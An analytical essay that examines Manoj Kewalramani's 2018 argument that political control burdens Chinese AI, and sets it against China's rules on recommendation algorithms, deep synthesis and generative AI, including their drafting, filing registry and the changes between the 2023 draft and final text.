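# Manoj Kewalramani on Political Control and Innovation in China's AI Rules

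## Who Kewalramani is and which Chinese rules are at issue

Manoj Kewalramani is an Indian analyst of Chinese politics at the Takshashila Institution, a public-policy think tank in Bengaluru. Most of his work is on what the Chinese Communist Party's leaders tell their own officials and what they want from the rest of the world, and only a small part is on AI. His longest text on AI found so far, *China's Quest for AI Leadership* (2018), warned that tighter political control could undermine the industry. China later issued three rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

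Kewalramani was a journalist before he became a researcher. He worked in the Indian and Chinese media for more than ten years, helping to build digital newsrooms and train younger colleagues, according to *Manoj Kewalramani*, a short biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In August 2022, he testified as an expert witness before the commission, which advises the US Congress, on China's zero-COVID policy of trying to stamp out every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing. He testified again in 2024.

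Kewalramani now chairs the Geostrategy Programme at the Takshashila Institution. His staff profile there, *Manoj Kewalramani*, lists three books. *Smokeless War* (2021) is about China's political and diplomatic conduct during the pandemic, *China as a Rising Norm Entrepreneur* (2024) is about Xi Jinping's global initiatives on development, security and civilisation, and *Taming the Dragon* (2026) is about how India should live with China. None of them is about AI, though an older profile on Takshashila's teaching site includes Chinese "approaches to new technologies" among his interests. He has also held visiting or non-resident posts at think tanks in Washington and Singapore, and at MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

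Many China-watchers know him for his newsletters. The weekly *Eye on China* follows Chinese affairs from an Indian point of view, and *Tracking People's Daily* summarises and comments on the party's newspaper every day. The issue of 2 April 2025, for instance, covered that morning's items on India-China ties, the trade war with the United States, the foreign minister's trip to Russia and Yunnan province's support for private business (Kewalramani, 2025).

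### Why anyone reads the People's Daily

The *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, is dull, but Kewalramani reads it because the leadership uses it to tell the party's nearly 100 million members what it wants. Other Chinese media then adopt the same line. In *How to Grok the CCP*, he told Schneider that he reads the paper to learn what the top leaders are doing and saying, and for the ideological tone, from which he expects policy to follow. He does not rely on it for news, since a flood or an explosion may not make the front page.

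The technique consists mostly of tracking phrases. In an interview with Peaple (2022), *Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People's Daily, Daily*, he said he looks at when a slogan enters the paper, how often it recurs, what appears alongside it, and when it disappears. His example was "common prosperity", a slogan about inequality that Xi Jinping pushed in August 2021. Over the following months the paper ran many pieces explaining that the phrase did not mean hard redistribution or a welfare state. By the spring of 2022 officials were using it in passing, and the premier's annual report had mentioned it once. Kewalramani concluded that the leadership had made it a lower priority.

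The same technique works on AI policy, at least in hindsight. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" back through Chinese state media in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He found that it first appeared in 2017, during a party backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A binding rule on recommendation algorithms followed at the end of 2021. An attentive reader could therefore have seen the direction of policy four years early, but would have struggled to predict the year of the rule.

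Kewalramani concedes this. When Beijing clamped down on online education in 2021, investment-bank analysts found a 2014 speech by Xi and said they should have seen it coming. Kewalramani told Peaple in response that Xi "says a lot of things". Zero-COVID is a more awkward case for him. In the same interview, in May 2022, he said that regular readers of the paper had known from very early on that the policy would not shift. They were right until the government dropped it that December.

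Some of the other limits come from the party's habits. The system is secretive, and its language is often vague on purpose, because a leader who sets only a broad goal gives lower officials room to experiment and avoids blame if they fail. Readers add another limit if they stick to official texts, since they miss the arguments among Chinese scholars and may come away thinking that everybody in China agrees. Kewalramani made that point to Schneider, and added that his own Chinese leaves much to be desired, though machine translation helps with the gist.

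He also told Schneider that a student should start with the speeches, then read the long guidelines of the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, and then the laws, regulations and rules. He warned that departments sometimes interpret the same guideline very differently, so the student has to compare what the leadership announced with how each ministry interpreted it. For AI, the department to look at is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which led the drafting of all three rules.

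### The regulator

The CAC began as a propaganda office. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to May 2011, when the State Council created a unit to clean up the internet, manage online news and coordinate the government's online propaganda. In 2014 the party merged that unit with the staff of a new leading group on cybersecurity, which Xi chaired. A 2018 reorganisation turned the group into a permanent commission and placed the CAC directly under the Central Committee, as one institution with a party name and a state name. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*.

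Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 gave the CAC further powers over cybersecurity, data and personal information, and it has used them aggressively. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security.

Given its history, the CAC was likely to treat AI first as a question of what people see online. According to Sheehan, the agency brings an issue to the Central Committee and, once the committee approves, writes the draft, often with experts from think tanks close to other ministries. It then brings those ministries in as co-signatories so that they will help enforce the rules. Sheehan found no sign that Xi personally managed the AI rules the way he managed zero-COVID. Many of the provisions originated with academics and think tanks.

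### The three rules

China has no general AI statute like the European Union's AI Act. It regulates one kind of application at a time. According to an interview published in July 2026 by ISDP (2026), a Stockholm policy institute, China has about five major instruments, of which these three came first.

The algorithm recommendation provisions date from 31 December 2021 and took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued them with the ministries of industry and public security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices competition. They apply to services in mainland China that use algorithms to provide information to users. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, the broad definition covers personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, generated content and systems that dispatch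 workers. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) gives as examples TikTok's videos, the shifts assigned by the delivery platform Meituan and the air fares shown by the travel site Ctrip. Accounts differ on what problem prompted the rule. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* stresses public anger over price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers. Sheehan puts the party's fear of losing control of the news first, and thinks officials added the other concerns along the way. The official explanation, as reported in Qilu Evening News' *不得利用算法实施影响网络舆论行为* (2022), covers both and mentions "ideological security" before fairness and users' rights. That order slightly supports Sheehan's account, though his evidence from 2017 is stronger support.

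The CAC and the ministries of industry and public security then issued the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The technology company Tencent popularised the term as a milder alternative to "deepfakes". The provisions responded to deepfakes, which fraudsters were using and which the party had come to regard as a threat to its control of information. Face swaps and cloned voices were the obvious targets, but the definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English version of the text, also includes question-and-answer dialogue. China had therefore issued rules whose wording covered chatbots five days before OpenAI released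 ChatGPT.

The interim measures were a response to ChatGPT. CAC officials decided that the deep synthesis provisions were inadequate because labels help against fake videos but do much less about text written by a language model, and because the provisions covered only services delivered over the internet. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies signed the final text of 10 July: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 15 August and cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) excludes companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering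 it to that public. Asia Society notes that this exemption was missing from the draft, and Sheehan calls the final version "significantly less restrictive".

### Rules and laws

None of the three is a law in the strict sense. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* describes a four-level ranking, with the constitution first and laws second. Administrative regulations from the State Council are on the third level, along with judicial interpretations and military regulations. Departmental rules are on the fourth, along with local legislation.

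Laws, administrative regulations and the algorithm recommendation provisions differ in who has to agree to them. China Daily's official English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) says that a law going through the standing committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, needs the votes of a majority of all the committee's members. The president then signs the order that promulgates it. The premier signs administrative regulations. The CAC adopted the algorithm recommendation provisions at one of its own office meetings on 16 November 2021, without a vote by the legislature. Three other departments consented, and the heads of all four bodies signed.

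Such rules are quick to make. The interim measures, for example, took three months from draft to final text. The rules bind companies, but much of their force comes from higher laws that all three cite as their basis, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where no higher law sets a penalty, the fine under the algorithm recommendation provisions is capped at 100,000 yuan, roughly US$15,000. DiDi's US$1.2 billion fine, by contrast, came under the higher laws.

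"Departmental rule" may also not be the right name. China Justice Observer classifies the algorithm recommendation provisions as a departmental rule, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, uses the term for the other two. But departmental rules come from agencies of the State Council, and the CAC sits under the party. DigiChina points out that the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" where one would expect "departmental rules", so the CAC's rules may be a category of their own. The question probably matters less for these three, since ordinary ministries also signed each of them.

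### Three aims

Sheehan finds three main goals behind the rules: to make the technology serve the party, above all by controlling information; to deal with AI's effects on society and the economy; and to help China lead the world in AI. Kewalramani's argument depends on the first and third goals. The first covers two rather different kinds of duty.

Ideological control means requiring content to carry the party's values and political direction. A news app, for example, must give its front page to items that fit the "mainstream value orientations". The interim measures name the core socialist values, the party's official list of twelve values from prosperity to friendliness. Content security means requiring companies to keep out prohibited material, such as obscene text produced by a chatbot. Innovation goals are the state's aims for the technology itself, such as opening more public data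 for training models, which the interim measures promise.

The first two aims overlap. A ban on inciting people to overturn the socialist system is a content security rule because it specifies what a company must keep out, but its purpose is political. However, content security is easier to test. A company can check its model against a list of forbidden outputs, whereas it is much harder to define what counts as upholding a value. Some duties fit none of the three aims. The protections for couriers' pay and rest, for instance, address a complaint about working conditions.

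## Kewalramani's argument that political control holds back AI

Kewalramani published *China's Quest for AI Leadership* in October 2018, more than three years before the first of the three rules took effect. It examines the State Council's July 2017 plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the paper is about industrial policy, from chip imports to start-up funding. The argument about political control takes up part of one paragraph at the very end. In the opening summary, Kewalramani mentions control only as a further risk, after wasteful investment and alongside trade friction. Kewalramani's *Breaking down China's AI ambitions* (2018), an edited excerpt that the Indian news site FactorDaily ran three days after the paper appeared, omits the point about socialist values.

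This is the point Kewalramani made about Chinese AI that is most directly relevant to the rules that followed, though it was not his main one.

### The argument and the Toutiao apology

Laid out as premises, the closing paragraph runs roughly like this:

1. The party needs algorithms to follow core socialist values.
2. Meeting that need costs innovation and makes China less attractive to foreign talent.
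3. Leadership in AI depends on both.
4. So political control works against the 2030 goal.

Kewalramani assumes, without saying so, that leadership depends on innovation and talent. He needs this assumption to get from the harms he describes to his conclusion. He expected control to have "an adverse impact" on China's bid for leadership, but did not say that the bid would fail.

His example was Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance and its news app Toutiao, which uses algorithms to pick stories for each reader. In April 2018 regulators closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, and Zhang published an apology. This was part of the backlash against ByteDance to which Sheehan traced the origins of the first rule. For Kewalramani, the apology showed how hard it is for the party to develop AI while making sure that algorithms adhere to its values. A news app's recommendation algorithm, for example,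 learns from what readers click on, which is not always what the party wants them to read.

Kewalramani called this an extension of an old dilemma between stability and growth. Successive Chinese leaders have wanted economic growth but worried that it might disrupt social order. He thought the most pressing form of the dilemma for AI in 2018 was employment, because machines that replace workers could cause unrest. He listed the loosening of political control among the "other concerns". He also saw unease in the State Council's plan, which calls for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable".

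The premise about the party's needs has held up well. In 2018 it rested on one apology, but the party has since turned the demand into binding rules. The first of them obliged companies to intervene in what their systems recommend, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes. Under the 2023 draft on generative AI, content was to reflect core socialist values, according to Koetse in *Cyberspace Administration of China Lays Out Rules for Generative AI Content*. Koetse also reports that some people in China expected such rules to make the country fall behind in generative AI. They shared Kewalramani's worry, though their expectation does not show that China did fall behind.

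### The cost to innovation

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that political control harms innovation, but the paper gives little support for it. Kewalramani writes that the party's objective "impinges negatively on innovation" but does not estimate the harm or explain how it arises. A company might spend money on censors instead of engineers, or drop a promising product that could get it into trouble, but the paper gives no example of either.

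Kewalramani makes a more specific complaint in a section on research. In 2018 the State Council issued a regulation on scientific data that required government-funded researchers to submit their data for review before using it in papers for foreign journals. Privately funded researchers had to report their work first if it touched on state secrets, national security or the public interest. Kewalramani thought this would deepen political control over research and over collaboration with foreigners.

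That harm is plausible, since a review takes time and a foreign co-author may not want to wait for it. However, it comes from secrecy, and a laboratory could face it without building any system related to socialist values. It therefore supports the broad claim that political control hurts science better than the narrower claim about algorithms. Kewalramani also describes a "black economy" in Chinese research, which he blames on numerical targets and pressure to make breakthroughs. He expected tighter political control to prolong it, but did not say why.

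Some of Kewalramani's own figures are evidence against this argument. Chinese authors made up 10% of those presenting papers at a leading American AI conference in 2012 and 23% in 2017, while the American share fell from 41% to 34%. On one citation measure for 2017, China ranked third in AI, behind the United States and Britain. Xi came to power at the end of 2012, so Chinese research improved while he was tightening control. It might have improved faster without him, which is impossible to test, but these figures alone don't suggest that control did much damage.

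ByteDance also fits the argument poorly. Zhang's apology is good evidence that the party could discipline an AI company, but poor evidence that discipline slowed the company down. ByteDance went on to become one of the most successful internet businesses in the world, and TikTok, its video app for users outside China, passed a billion monthly users in 2021.

ByteDance's growth does not refute Kewalramani either. The company runs a separate app, Douyin, for users in mainland China, so much of its worldwide success came in markets where the party's content rules do not apply. A defender of his argument could say that ByteDance did best where it had the most freedom, but a critic could reply that its engineers learned their trade in China, under the kind of pressure Kewalramani thought would hold them back. One company's history cannot settle this, because we cannot know how ByteDance would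 have done without party control.

Kewalramani's paper also contains evidence for a difficulty he does not raise, which is that political control may have helped Chinese AI firms by creating demand for their products. He describes the Chinese state as a regulator, investor, partner and consumer of AI. It was buying facial recognition and big-data systems for traffic management, security and "stability". State-owned companies were also ready customers, since adopting new technology was often a political imperative for them. He saw early gains for Chinese firms in facial recognition, among other fields.

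The party's desire for control also created demand for AI. A company that sells cameras to the police benefits when the government wants to watch people, while a company that runs a news feed or a chatbot has to restrict its own product. The net effect on AI could be positive or negative, and it probably varies a lot by type of AI. Kewalramani's argument is most convincing for systems that produce or select content for the public, which are the systems the three rules cover.

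### Foreign talent

Kewalramani is more careful about talent in the body of the paper than at the end. In the body, he writes that censorship and a more strictly walled internet "can potentially hamper" China's appeal to foreign specialists. He adds that Western countries would have a similar problem if anti-immigrant movements kept growing. In the final paragraph, he states without qualification that the party's demands reduce China's attractiveness.

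Kewalramani had no direct evidence, such as a survey of researchers who had turned down jobs in China. The evidence he did have was mixed. China was offering very competitive salaries and easier visas, and more Chinese students were coming home after studying abroad. Between 2017 and 2018 the country climbed 11 places in a talent ranking by INSEAD, a business school, but only to 43rd. It still trailed the United States and the larger European countries.

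It is also unclear how much China needed foreigners. Kewalramani cites the *People's Daily* for a shortage of more than 5 million AI professionals in China, and Tencent for an estimate of about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide. The two sources must have been counting different things, but if both figures are roughly right, hiring every specialist in the world would have filled about 6% of the gap. The rest would have to come from Chinese universities, and the education ministry was already planning 50 new AI research centres by 2020 and courses for 5,000 students and 500 teachers within five years.

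The premise could still hold if it is about a few hundred outstanding researchers, who may matter more to leadership in AI than millions of ordinary engineers and can choose where to live. Kewalramani says that China lacked enough "high-quality" talent, but he does not separate outstanding researchers from ordinary engineers, so it is hard to know how much weight he gave to the researchers.

### Privacy law and suspicion abroad

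Kewalramani discusses privacy law while explaining why many people thought China had an advantage in data, not as another complaint about control. China was framing laws to stop companies from misusing personal data, he wrote, without placing the same restrictions on the state. Weak privacy protection left companies with plenty of data. The state's influence over those companies also made it easier to share resources and coordinate, whereas democratic governments had to weigh privacy against business interests.

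Kewalramani argued that political control holds back Chinese AI indirectly. A system meant for the whole world has to learn from varied data, he said, so large amounts of data are not enough. He cited Meitu, a Chinese selfie-beautifying app that ran into a controversy over racism, which he attributed to limited data. Chinese computer-vision companies were therefore looking abroad. Governments and customers there worried about the companies' links with the Chinese state and could shut them out as a result.

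This is a clearer mechanism than any he offers for socialist values. A company that cannot refuse its own government will struggle to convince a foreign government to trust it with data, and the long dispute in the United States over TikTok's Chinese ownership fits the pattern. But this suspicion has little to do with what the algorithms recommend, and it would remain even if China dropped every reference to socialist values from its rules.

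### Command innovation

Kewalramani devotes far more of the paper to what he calls command innovation, in which the state directs the development of a technology and puts scale before efficiency and quality. This argument differs from the one about values, because a government could waste a fortune on AI companies without controlling their content. Both problems stem from the party's power over companies and officials.

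The process starts with the State Council's 2017 plan, which set targets for the core AI industry to exceed RMB 150 billion by 2020 and reach RMB 1 trillion by 2030. Core AI means general-purpose technologies, as opposed to their uses in particular industries. Estimates of the industry's size in 2017 ranged from about RMB 15 billion to RMB 34 billion, so to meet the 2020 target it would have to grow to between four and ten times its size in three years.

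Local officials then respond to the national target. Xi had made "political integrity" the main criterion for promotion and had told local party organisations that their fundamental task was to carry out the centre's decisions. Ambitious provincial leaders therefore had good reason to announce big AI plans, and by May 2018 at least 18 provinces, regions and municipalities had done so. A Chinese research firm found that the 2020 targets in 12 of these plans totalled about RMB 429 billion, nearly three times the target for the whole country. Kewalramani saw local governments competing for Beijing's approval and for private capital, and he expected them to protect their own firms and distort the market.

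In November 2017 the central government also named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as national champions in AI, assigning each its own field and promising state support. Kewalramani thought that assured support would weaken competition and make people tolerate poor results. He pointed to accusations that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, had passed off the work of human interpreters as the output of its translation software.

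He took robotics as a preview. China aimed to make 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020, and state media reported that it reached that target in 2017. Yet domestic suppliers lost market share to foreign ones, falling from 32.7% of the Chinese market in 2016 to 26.8% in 2017.

This argument is better supported than the one about values because it explains who does what and why, but it also has gaps. The RMB 429 billion is a total of local officials' ambitions. It shows that they were promising too much, but nobody had yet spent the money or built the surplus capacity. One year's fall in market share is also little evidence for predicting the future of another industry. Nor does waste rule out success, since a country can fund many bad companies and still end up with a few good ones. MERICS, which Kewalramani cites on the danger of overcapacity, said in the same sentence that local enthusiasm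 would "accelerate China's AI development considerably".

Kewalramani credited China with a huge market, plenty of capital, an increasingly educated and entrepreneurial workforce, easy access to data and a government eager to use them all, a combination he called "a potent recipe to foster innovation". Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2017, against 38% for American ones. He argued that command innovation, foreign hostility and political control would keep China from making the most of these advantages. This argument is harder to test than a prediction of failure, because testing it means comparing China with a hypothetical, freer China.

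### What he has said since 2018

Kewalramani has no known comments on any of the three rules. He may well have discussed them in his daily newsletter, so the lack of known comments doesn't indicate his opinion of them. His known remarks on AI and online control are brief and date from 2025 and 2026.

Kewalramani's newsletter covered two study sessions of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the party. At such a session, the members listen to an expert and Xi gives a speech, which officials then treat as guidance. The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) uses material from the newsletter to summarise Xi's messages at both sessions, but it does not include Kewalramani's verdict on them.

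The session of 25 April 2025 was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation with commentary from a research centre at Georgetown University. Xi wanted China to achieve superiority in AI and to improve its own chips and software. He also asked for new laws, monitoring of risks and AI that stays "safe, reliable, and controllable", the same words Kewalramani had picked out of the 2017 plan. The leadership, at least, still thought it could have both growth and control.

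On 28 November 2025 the Politburo met again, this time to study how to govern the internet. Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving long-term mechanisms for cyberspace governance* (2025) reported Xi as saying that the party had strengthened "mainstream values" online since 2012 and dealt effectively with unhealthy content. He wanted officials to give more guidance to platforms, people who run their own news accounts and agencies that manage influencers, so that they would all spread "positive energy". The Takshashila Institution's summary adds that Xi saw AI and big data as both a challenge to this work and a new way to support it.

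Kewalramani called the speech "immensely important", according to Hu (2025) in *Xi Jinping*, an article in the magazine Bitter Winter, but Hu does not report why. The rest of the article gives Hu's own reading, that the party plans to use AI to detect dissent and crush it before it surfaces. Hu writes that Xi explicitly called for using AI to help officials understand public opinion. But in CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a partial translation of the official report, the passage about learning what people want concerns officials' use of the internet and does not mention AI. Hu's forecast of where policy is heading may be right, but there is no sign that Kewalramani shares it.

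CSET's own, milder commentary concludes that Xi regards AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control of the internet. If so, Kewalramani's 2018 argument that control burdens AI needs an amendment he has not made. A party that expects AI to make control easier has a reason to want better AI, and to be careful about how heavily it burdens the companies that make it.

Kewalramani gives the fullest recent statement of his own views in *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance*, the 11 March 2026 issue of Tracking People's Daily. The issue introduces a long article by Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology, who argues that China and the United States now lead the world in AI and that China is better at applying it on a large scale. Kewalramani called the article "an extremely important read" because it shows how a significant part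 of the Chinese elite thinks about AI, but he disagreed with some of it. Since he can call something important without approving of it, his two words on Xi's speech do not necessarily signal approval either.

Miao counts state guidance among China's strengths, but in 2018 Kewalramani had blamed state direction for waste. Kewalramani reports Miao's view in his introduction without challenging it. He recommends Miao's ideas on financing AI companies and on regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under supervision and with looser rules. On jobs, Miao compares AI with earlier waves of technology and is fairly relaxed, but Kewalramani is less sure, because AI threatens more than work that is "dirty, tiring, arduous, and dangerous". In 2018 he had also put employment first among the dangers, ahead of any loss of political control.

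## How the three aims meet in the text of the rules

All three rules require companies to serve the party's values, but the clauses are brief and too vague for a company to tell when it has done enough. Article 6 of the algorithm recommendation provisions requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Article 4 of the deep synthesis provisions calls for the "correct political direction", and Article 4 of the interim measures requires both providers and users to uphold the core socialist values.

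Article 11 of the algorithm recommendation provisions requires providers to let staff override the algorithm and to show content that fits mainstream values on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows. Yet Article 14 forbids them to manipulate hot searches or rankings to influence public opinion. Read together, the two articles require companies to skew hot-search lists for the party but forbid them to do so for themselves or paying clients.

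The value clauses also carry no fine of their own. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, Article 31 lists the breaches that can be fined under the rule itself, such as failing to file an algorithm or offer an off switch. Articles 6 and 11 are not on the list, and Article 32 refers officials to other laws and regulations instead. Officials also have blunter methods than fines. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reports that the CAC ordered app stores in April 2018 to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

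The content security duties are more numerous and more practical. Recommendation services must keep a database of features for recognising unlawful information, delete any they find, keep records and report it. In AGORA's text of the deep synthesis provisions, providers must check users' inputs and the resulting outputs, verify users' identities and rebut false information that people spread with their tools. Some of this is also political, since the prohibited uses include harming "the image of the nation".

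Innovation barely appears in the first two rules. Each has a phrase about the healthy development or progress of the services it covers, but neither commits the state to doing anything, as the later interim measures do.

### Labels, off switches, prices and couriers

Several of the best-known clauses serve two aims at once, or none of the three.

The deep synthesis provisions require providers to attach a technical marker to everything users make with their service, and to add a visible label where the content could mislead the public, as with a cloned voice, a swapped face or a chatbot that writes like a person. Nobody may remove the marker or the label. These measures serve content security by helping officials trace fakes, and they also protect people from fraud. They have little to do with ideology, since the labels are the same whatever the politics of the content. Labelling also burdens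 companies much less than a ban would.

Article 17 of the algorithm recommendation provisions lets users switch off recommendations and delete the tags that a service has attached to them. The right to switch off recommendations is mainly a consumer right, but it may also suit the party. In 2017 the *People's Daily* website complained that algorithms trapped readers in an "information cocoon", and a reader who turns off personalisation probably sees more of the common front page, where Article 11 calls for mainstream content. Nothing in Sheehan's history of the rule suggests that the drafters planned this effect.

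Article 21 forbids "unreasonably" different prices or terms based on a customer's habits. For example, a travel site may not charge a loyal customer more because its data show that she never compares fares. The rule is ordinary consumer protection and serves none of the three aims.

Under Article 20, platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. Sheehan traces the clause to a September 2020 exposé in the magazine *Renwu* about couriers who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me. The article went viral, and advisers who worked on the draft rule told him it had prompted the clause. Meituan later said its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan did not measure whether couriers' lives improved, but anecdotes suggested the work was still gruelling.

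Police were detaining the leaders of courier strikes in the same period, so the motive was probably stability as well as fairness. This clause fits Kewalramani's 2018 worry about jobs and unrest better than it fits his point about socialist values, though he has not made that connection himself.

### How the clauses got there

In Sheehan's account, the party's wish to control information started the process, and others then widened it. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming of ByteDance told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily* replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. Until then the party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let software decide which stories to feature.

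The CAC knew more about censorship than about AI. In 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a committee to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes with companies and universities. A think tank under the industry ministry led the committee. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. It sends a draft to its own bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and finally back to the ministries.

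Each group could influence the text. A clause against monopolistic uses of algorithms appeared in the first rule when the market regulator joined as a signatory, and Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for it. Tencent had mixed success with its milder term, "deep synthesis". The company's 2020 report described so many uses beyond face-swapping that it may have encouraged the CAC to regulate them all.

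Sheehan's evidence is strongest on the couriers, because he spoke to people involved. He concedes that he does not know how Tencent's term got into the draft, and most drafting happened in private. Still, his account complicates Kewalramani's 2018 argument, in which "the party" is a single actor with a single need. Ministries, scholars and companies could bargain over how control would work and what it would cost, but Sheehan says few of them would have challenged the ideology itself.

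### Two views from Takshashila

Two commentaries from Takshashila, Kewalramani's institution, discussed the August 2021 draft of the algorithm rules. Sapni G.K., a research analyst there, wrote in The Hindu that the draft addressed pressing issues, and welcomed users' control over their tags and the protection of workers. Sapni G.K. wanted India to start its own debate on regulating algorithms, but not to copy the censorship and social control in the Chinese draft.

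The other commentary, in The Diplomat, also welcomed many of the clauses and criticized those on mainstream values as overreach. It predicted that few people would use the off switch, because most are happy with what the algorithm picks or will not make the effort. It also warned that a broad reading of the ban on "addictive" recommendations could hurt legitimate businesses such as the video app Kuaishou, whose users scroll through an endless feed.

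One of its objections looks mistaken. It argued that Article 9's requirement for complete "feature databases" conflicted with the way recommendation systems constantly change. In the final text, at least, those databases hold features for spotting unlawful content, not the signals a system uses to guess a reader's tastes.

Takshashila's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations*, which links to the Diplomat piece, describes the views in it as personal, so they are not the institution's or Kewalramani's. Both commentaries object to the value clauses mainly because the clauses are authoritarian, and neither offers evidence for Kewalramani's claim about innovation.

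### The algorithm registry and the security assessment

The algorithm recommendation provisions created the registry, and the two later rules reuse it. On paper it works like this:

1. The provider decides whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rule defines neither phrase, and the first published filings, in August 2022, even included apps that recommend parenting tips.
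2. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider files its name, the type and use of the algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to publish. The online form also asks which datasets trained the algorithm and whether the input data include biometric or identity information.
3. The CAC or its provincial office checks that the papers are complete. It then has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish a short version, or to refuse and explain why.
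4. The provider displays the number in its app or on its website. It must update the filing within ten working days of a change, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service.

The same app can need several filings. Sheehan reports that some companies made more than five, one for each algorithm. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that CAC officials at one meeting understood so little of the technology that ByteDance's staff used metaphors to explain it.

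The security assessment is a separate duty for the same class of services. The provider assesses its own system, and regulators can then do their own assessment and set a deadline for fixing any problems. The deep synthesis provisions extend the duty to tools that edit faces or voices, or that generate content concerning national security or the nation's image. The provider can do this assessment itself or hire a professional body. Companies that supply the underlying technology must do the same, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

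Sheehan found that the registry became close to a licence in practice once chatbots arrived in 2023, although formally the provider files after launch and officials check only whether the papers are complete. Regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. In October 2023 a standards body drafted tests for models to pass before filing. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of the answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by having its chatbot refuse them all.

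The CAC made the procedure stricter in the same year that it softened the text of the rules, so anyone who judged the burden on chatbots by the published rules alone would underestimate it.

### The April draft and the July text

The 2023 draft alarmed specialists for mostly technical reasons. It required generated content to be "true and accurate" and set a similar requirement for training data (Huang, Toner and colleagues, *Translation*, 2023). Language models learn patterns in text and have no built-in way to tell true statements from false ones. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert comments on the draft, Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought the data rules might push Chinese teams to build better filters. But she expected that the teams would mainly struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign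 rivals.

The CAC gave way on most of this. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compare the two versions and attribute several of the changes to feedback from lawyers, research institutes and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. The main differences are these:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China |
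| Training data | Provider must ensure accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve quality |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report; no fixed deadline |
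| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services able to shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Support for development | One article | Three articles |
| Issuing agencies | One | Seven |

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. Toner noticed that although the draft's second article mentioned research, every later article applied only to providers of products and services. The final text may just have clarified what the drafters already meant. That still matters to laboratories, which no longer have to guess whether the rules cover their research.

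The new articles on development commit to "equal emphasis on development and security", encourage Chinese work on chips and algorithms, and call for shared computing resources and more public training data. The draft had already supported innovation in algorithms and frameworks, but the final text gives innovation much more space. Sun and Zeng note that agencies other than the CAC, such as the science and industry ministries, took on the job of promoting AI. These agencies have a reason to resist rules that would stifle the industry they are supposed to build.

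Not every change favoured companies. The final text allows the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Providers may also have to explain during inspections where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. The final text gives users new duties and drops the draft's ban on profiling them from what they type.

### A forbidden answer under both texts

If a public chatbot answered a question about Taiwan by arguing for formal independence, officials would probably call the answer incitement to separatism, which both texts prohibit.

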